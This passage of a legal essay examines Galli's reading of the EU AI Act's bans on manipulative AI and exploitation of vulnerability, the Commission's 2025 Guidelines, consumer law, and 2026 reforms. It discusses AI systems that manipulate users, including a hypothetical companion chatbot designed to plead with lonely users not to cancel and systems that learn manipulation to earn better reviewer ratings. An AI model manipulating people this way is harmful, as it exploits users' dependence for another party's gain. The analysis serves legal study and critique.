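Galli finds only traces of this in the Act. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but he doubts that this is enough. He cites a 2019 experiment in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient salespeople, while disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. The result shows why a company would prefer not to disclose, but it gives less support to Galli's doubts about transparency, because it suggests that disclosure can change people's behaviour a great deal.

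The paper's clearest mistake is in its discussion of purpose, where Galli describes Article 5(1)(a) as a ban on subliminal techniques. By December 2024 the ban also covered manipulative and deceptive techniques, which the paper does not discuss. Galli asks whether the ban covers dark patterns and hypernudging, and warns that it may remain a statement of intent. Contissa and colleagues had made the same complaint, in nearly the same terms, about the 2021 proposal. Galli does not argue against the new wording, though there was a case to make, starting with the word "purposefully".

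### Interaction as a "specific social situation"

Galli uses the phrase "specific social situation" in Article 5(1)(b) to bring his account of vulnerability into the law without an amendment. He first looks at what sociologists mean by a social situation. Erving Goffman used the term for a setting where people are present together and monitor one another. Galli relies more on the social psychologists Michael Argyle, Adrian Furnham and Jean Ann Graham, who in 1981 described social situations through nine features: goals, rules, roles, a repertoire of relevant behaviour, sequences of behaviour, shared concepts, a physical setting, language, and the difficulties and skills involved.

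He then applies this description to AI. The system takes a role such as adviser or companion, and the person becomes a learner or a dependent user, for example. The person pursues a goal through a sequence of steps. The interface is the setting, and the system adapts its vocabulary and tone to the occasion. Galli concludes that an interaction with AI can be analysed as a social situation, and that the term "specific social situation" is flexible enough to include it. Providers and deployers would then have to assess how vulnerable their design makes people. They might also have to reduce that vulnerability, for instance by monitoring how people interact with the system over time. He leaves the details for later.

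Article 5(1)(b) requires a vulnerability that is due to the situation. The nine features describe a job interview or a dinner party equally well, and they do not indicate whether anyone there is vulnerable. Only the five design factors could establish that, so Galli's argument needs an account of how an authority should combine them with the nine features, which he does not give.

The proposal could protect some users of companion chatbots. For example, an adult with no disability and a comfortable income might talk to one every night for a year and come to depend on it. The company might then have the chatbot use that attachment to sell expensive subscriptions. The usual readings of age, disability, poverty or minority status wouldn't cover this user, even though the dependence is real and the product created it. The term "specific social situation" describes the relationship rather well.

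But the proposal goes beyond such cases. If every interaction with AI qualifies, the word "specific" excludes nothing, and "age" and "disability" become superfluous, because a child who uses a chatbot is already covered as a user. *Vulnerability*, an essay on the website Transformative Private Law, argues more generally that the term becomes less precise once everyone is potentially vulnerable, unless degrees of vulnerability can be distinguished.

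The reading would also undermine the distinction between the two bans. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority must show a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) requires neither. The European Commission says it omits the second condition because vulnerable people have a reduced capacity to make informed decisions. If all users counted as vulnerable, an authority could always use Article 5(1)(b) without having to prove a technique.

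Recital 29 also poses a difficulty for Galli. Its examples of a specific social or economic situation are people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The words "such as" show that the list is open, and the Oxford University Press essay would add people on lower incomes, migrants, and linguistic and sexual minorities. All of these are social positions that people hold before they use an app. The recital also refers to situations that make people "more vulnerable to exploitation", which implies a comparison with people who are less vulnerable. Galli quotes the recital's two examples earlier in the paper but does not return to them when he makes his proposal. Two months after the paper appeared, the European Commission took the narrower view that "specific" refers to a legal status or to membership of a vulnerable group, and excluded loneliness because anyone may experience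 it.

The penalties are another reason for caution. A breach can cost a business up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm CMS reports in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. A company that faces such a fine should be able to tell beforehand what the law forbids. The Oxford University Press essay suggests that this is probably why Article 5 is narrower than Article 7, which only instructs a regulator, though it still finds "social or economic situation" far from clear. Heavy fines are a reason to make a rule clear, but a clear rule can still be broad. Galli's rule is broad but unclear, because it lists five factors without giving them weights or setting a threshold.

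The best reply on Galli's behalf starts from his claim that vulnerability varies in degree. A spam filter creates almost none and a therapeutic chatbot may create a lot, so "specific" could mean those interactions in which design makes people unusually dependent. The system would still have to exploit the vulnerability, materially distort behaviour, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so a broad reading of one phrase would not ban an ordinary search engine or translation tool.

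This reply removes much of the worry that the ban would cover everything. It does less to give the word "specific" a meaning, because someone still has to decide how much dependence is enough, and the five factors do not always help. Autonomy, for example, does not help because Galli finds vulnerability both with systems that act alone and with those that people supervise. A narrower reading would cover only sustained relationships of dependence, as with the companion chatbot. That would give "specific" a meaning and keep the two bans distinct, though it would still go beyond the examples in Recital 29.

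The reply also depends almost entirely on "significant harm", a phrase that the paper quotes once and does not analyse. Alice, from Galli's thesis, would count as vulnerable under his reading because of how Facebook chose when to target her, but the leather jacket cost her a week's pocket money, which may not be significant harm.

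## Significant harm and the overlap with consumer law, 2025–2026

Both bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published the Guidelines, its non-binding interpretation of Article 5. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start with the Guidelines, which the Commission wrote to help them enforce the bans. The Commission wants these authorities to read Article 5 narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

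Galli raised his questions about Article 5 before the Guidelines appeared. His curriculum vitae lists a June 2025 seminar talk called "Vulnerability in the AI Act", but judging by their titles, none of the journal articles it lists for 2025 and 2026 is about the two bans. Judging how far the Guidelines answer his questions therefore requires comparing them with his earlier writing.

### What makes harm significant

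The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that harm to society may compound these. Its examples include a chatbot that encourages self-harm and one that offers fraudulent products. AI that steers people politically is less clearly covered, because the Commission treats harm to society only as an addition to the other kinds.

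To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission lists five considerations. It draws them by analogy from other EU law, citing two judgments on protected natural habitats:

- how severe the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine;
- the context, and effects that build up over time;
- the intensity of the harm and the number of people affected;
- how vulnerable those people are;
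- how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

The list does not weight its factors or set a monetary threshold. Injuries that seriously affect health count as significant harm, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. The Commission treats less severe harm as significant when the victims are children, older people or people with disabilities.

The third consideration seems to help only partly with the small, widespread influences that worried Galli in his thesis, because the Commission also writes that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. If an advertising system leads a million people like Jane to spend €20 each on cosmetics they would not otherwise have bought, the total is €20 million, but on the Commission's view these small losses do not add up to one significant harm. Accumulation helps only where the same person keeps losing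 money, for example €20 every week for several years.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. It can apply before any harm occurs. The Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took suitable measures to prevent it. A provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events the provider could not have known about.

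This makes the company's diligence part of the test, although Article 5 does not mention it. It gives companies a reason to test their systems and build in safeguards. The drawback is that the ban may protect only one of two people who suffer the same loss from the same technique, because the other used a product whose maker had taken more precautions.

### Where persuasion ends

The European Commission describes persuasion as telling people what a system is for and how it works, giving them accurate information, and leaving them able to weigh it. It describes manipulation as mostly covert, often exploiting cognitive biases, and tending to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can turn manipulation into persuasion, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. Compliance with data protection and consumer law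 also counts in a company's favour.

In one example that the Commission calls manipulation, an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Alice got a discount on her leather jacket, but the offer was timed in the same way, so the Commission and Galli seem to agree about the technique. The ban still would not cover her purchase unless losing a week's pocket money were significant harm, and at 18 she is too old for the stricter approach to children.

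Most online advertising falls between the two descriptions. People know they are looking at an advertisement and may know a system has personalised it, but they rarely know why it appeared at that moment. The Commission says only that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. Its definition of subliminal techniques is about as wide as the one Bermúdez and colleagues proposed, so ordinary marketing stays outside the ban mainly because it does not meet the harm condition.

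### Answers to Galli's questions

The European Commission treats dark patterns, which Galli had asked about, as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. Hypernudging, his other example, seems to fit the Commission's description of personalised manipulation, in which a system tailors persuasive messages to the information it has about someone.

The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough to cover a system that learns to manipulate without anyone intending it, whether from its training data or because manipulation earns it better ratings from human reviewers. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken precautions. The advertising loop in Galli's 2020 article could therefore count as purposefully manipulative if it learned to wear people down, though a court might read the word more narrowly.

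The Commission fills some of the gaps that Galli found in Article 5(1)(b). It takes some temporary hardship into account and accepts that vulnerabilities can combine and make the harm worse.

The Commission gives a fuller answer to Galli's question about whether a system must use information about a weakness to exploit it. It defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. Aiming advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes is exploitation, which matches Galli's payday-loan example. An app is not exploitative just because disabled people cannot use it, and a system with an accidental bias against poor people does not automatically exploit them.

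Targeting a proxy, such as a postcode, can count as exploitation if the proxy closely tracks a protected characteristic, but targeting broad clues, such as someone's phone model or how often they travel, does not. Providers and deployers also exploit people if they know that their system unlawfully discriminates against a group in a specific social or economic situation, know that significant harm is likely, and fail to correct it. Galli's health recommender, which ignored what patients could afford, would initially fall outside the ban. It could fall within the ban if its recommendations distorted patients' behaviour and the provider learned that they were discriminatory and ruinous but did nothing.

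### How the ban and the UCPD divide the field

The ban takes the idea of material distortion from the UCPD, and the European Commission advises authorities to draw on the directive's case law. Authorities need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed. They should normally consider the average member of the group the system targets. If that does not work, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider the particular person instead.

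That last step meets Galli's objection about the average consumer, but not his objection that a judge has no uninfluenced choice for comparison.

| | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | UCPD |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Any person, in any setting; point (b) only those with a listed vulnerability | Consumers in their dealings with traders |
| Practices covered | Only those that use AI | Commercial practices with or without AI |
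| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | No minimum; a likely effect on a transactional decision is enough |
| Who enforces | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | National consumer authorities and courts |
| Highest fine for a business | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In coordinated cross-border cases, a national maximum of at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned |

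EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the last figure and adds that the maximum must be at least €2 million if turnover data are unavailable. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities, which otherwise check product safety, can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

Recital 29 describes the ban as complementary to the UCPD, and unfair practices that cost consumers money remain unlawful whether or not a trader uses AI. The same practice can breach both laws and lead to enforcement under both. If a practice falls outside the ban because the harm is too small, that is not a defence under consumer law.

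The case for a narrow ban rests on this division. A rule backed by large fines needs to be clear, and lesser harms can be handled under consumer law, data protection law or the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries), which give authorities more room to fit the remedy to the case.

The argument from certainty is sound, but the Guidelines provide little of it. They leave the significance of harm, the effect on behaviour and the line between persuasion and manipulation to case-by-case assessment. A lender can learn from them that targeting desperate people is dangerous, but not how large a loss a customer may suffer before the ban applies.

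The argument from other laws depends on how well those laws work, and Galli had earlier found that the UCPD does not deal well with personalised persuasion, temporary vulnerability and interfaces that gently steer users. The European Commission now concedes part of this criticism. In the memorandum to its proposed consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it writes that the UCPD predates the data economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. Its own review had found gaps and legal uncertainty but concluded that the directive was still relevant and necessary.

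That supports Galli's doubts about relying on the UCPD. It is weaker support for a wider Article 5, because the obvious response to a gap in consumer law is to fix that law.

In the abstract of a later handbook chapter (*Individual Autonomy in AdTech*, 2025), Galli distinguishes four ways in which EU law protects autonomy in advertising technology: consent to data processing, transparency and control over how systems match advertisements to profiles, risk management by companies, and limits on exploiting users' information and the interface. He finds that these vary in effectiveness, and warns that handing protection over to platforms and regulators may turn users into "passive subjects" without real agency.

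The warning seems to apply to Article 5, though the abstract does not mention it. A ban that authorities enforce against companies may stop a harmful system without giving its users more control over the systems that remain. Consent and transparency are at least meant to provide that control, though Galli doubted in 2020 that disclosure was enough.

### An illustration: the companion chatbot

Suppose Marta, who is 45, earns a decent salary, has no disability and is lonely. She pays €10 a month for a companion chatbot and talks to it every evening. When she tries to cancel, it begs her to stay and tells her nobody else understands her as it does. The company designed it to do this with users whose messages suggest they are lonely. In one version, Marta stays for four more months and loses €40. In the other, she also buys upgrades and virtual gifts for two years and loses €8,000, most of her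 savings.

In both versions, the technique is probably one that Article 5(1)(a) covers. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements and push them into seriously harmful financial decisions. Marta's attempt to cancel is also useful evidence because it shows fairly well what she would have done without the plea. There was no such evidence for Jane's cosmetics purchase. An authority would still have to show that the plea appreciably impaired Marta's ability to make an informed decision.

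Marta's loss of €8,000 would probably be significant harm because of its effect on her savings, and the company could see her spending in its own records. A loss of €40 would not be, but that could change if the dependence itself harmed her. The Commission warns that a companion app may cause serious psychological harm by making users dependent on it, but it does not object to an app that is merely engaging and unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment. If Marta stopped sleeping and seeing her friends, even the €40 version might breach the ban. An authority would have to separate the app's effect from that of her existing loneliness.

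**Article 5(1)(b).** On the Commission's reading, neither version is a breach. It excludes loneliness, and Marta has no other vulnerability on the list.

On Galli's reading, her interaction with the chatbot would itself be the "specific social situation", and the company would be exploiting the dependence this creates. The €8,000 version would then probably be a breach. The €40 version still would not, because his reading does not change the harm condition. His proposal therefore matters only in the €8,000 version, where Article 5(1)(a) probably applies anyway.

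Galli's reading would matter more if the chatbot only offered its most attached users accurate descriptions of costly upgrades each night, without begging. An authority might then be unable to prove a manipulative technique. Under Galli's reading it would not need to, but it would still have to show that exploiting the attachment distorted what Marta bought.

The UCPD could apply to both versions, because the decision to keep paying is a transactional decision and the directive sets no minimum loss. If the chatbot falsely told Marta that she could not get a refund, that would be misleading. The emotional plea is a harder case. A court would have to treat it either as undue influence, though scholars disagree about whether soft steering qualifies, or as a breach of professional diligence, as Galli suggested for Alice. The meaning of "specific social situation" doesn't matter here, because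 the phrase comes from the AI Act.

The €40 version is therefore the one that tests whether other laws are enough. The UCPD may well cover it, but this is uncertain, and someone who has lost €40 has little reason to bring a claim that would settle the question.

### The law in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, after the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the amendments add two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, as the law firm Abreu Advogados notes in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

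Neither addition deals with distorted behaviour or exploited vulnerability. The regulation does not suspend or postpone the older prohibitions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But it gives the AI Office, a department of the Commission, new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Guidelines' original account of enforcement, which centres on national authorities, may therefore be incomplete. It is unclear whether any authority has yet applied Article 5(1)(a) or (b) in a published decision.

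The larger change may come from consumer law. The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would repeal the UCPD and put much of its content into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this would let the Commission itself pursue the most widespread infringements, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

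Several provisions would help Marta even in the €40 version. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, without requiring significant harm. The rule on vulnerable consumers would cover a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgment, which could include severe loneliness. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. They also note that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. Sibony is one of the two scholars who had found the UCPD inadequate on soft steering.

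Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would also have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. This would bring users closer than a ban would to the agency Galli wants them to have, but users already dependent on a feature may be the least likely to turn it off.

The proposal does less about targeted advertising. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 contains no such ban. It covers only profiling of people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, and profiling that uses special categories of data such as health or religion. Alice was 18, so her advertisement would break the rule only if inferences from websites about diets and depression count as health data. The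 general rules on unfair practices would still apply to her.

The KIDS Act, a separate proposal of September 2026, deals directly with companion chatbots. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make users emotionally dependent. The duty would cover services that minors can access, so Marta would benefit only if her chatbot were one of them. Roeingh observes that the AI Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind when they wrote Article 5(1), and that it is still hard to tell where engagement ends and dependency begins.

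In late November, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, was still discussing both texts as proposals, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Until then, the UCPD continues to govern the small losses that Article 5 leaves out.
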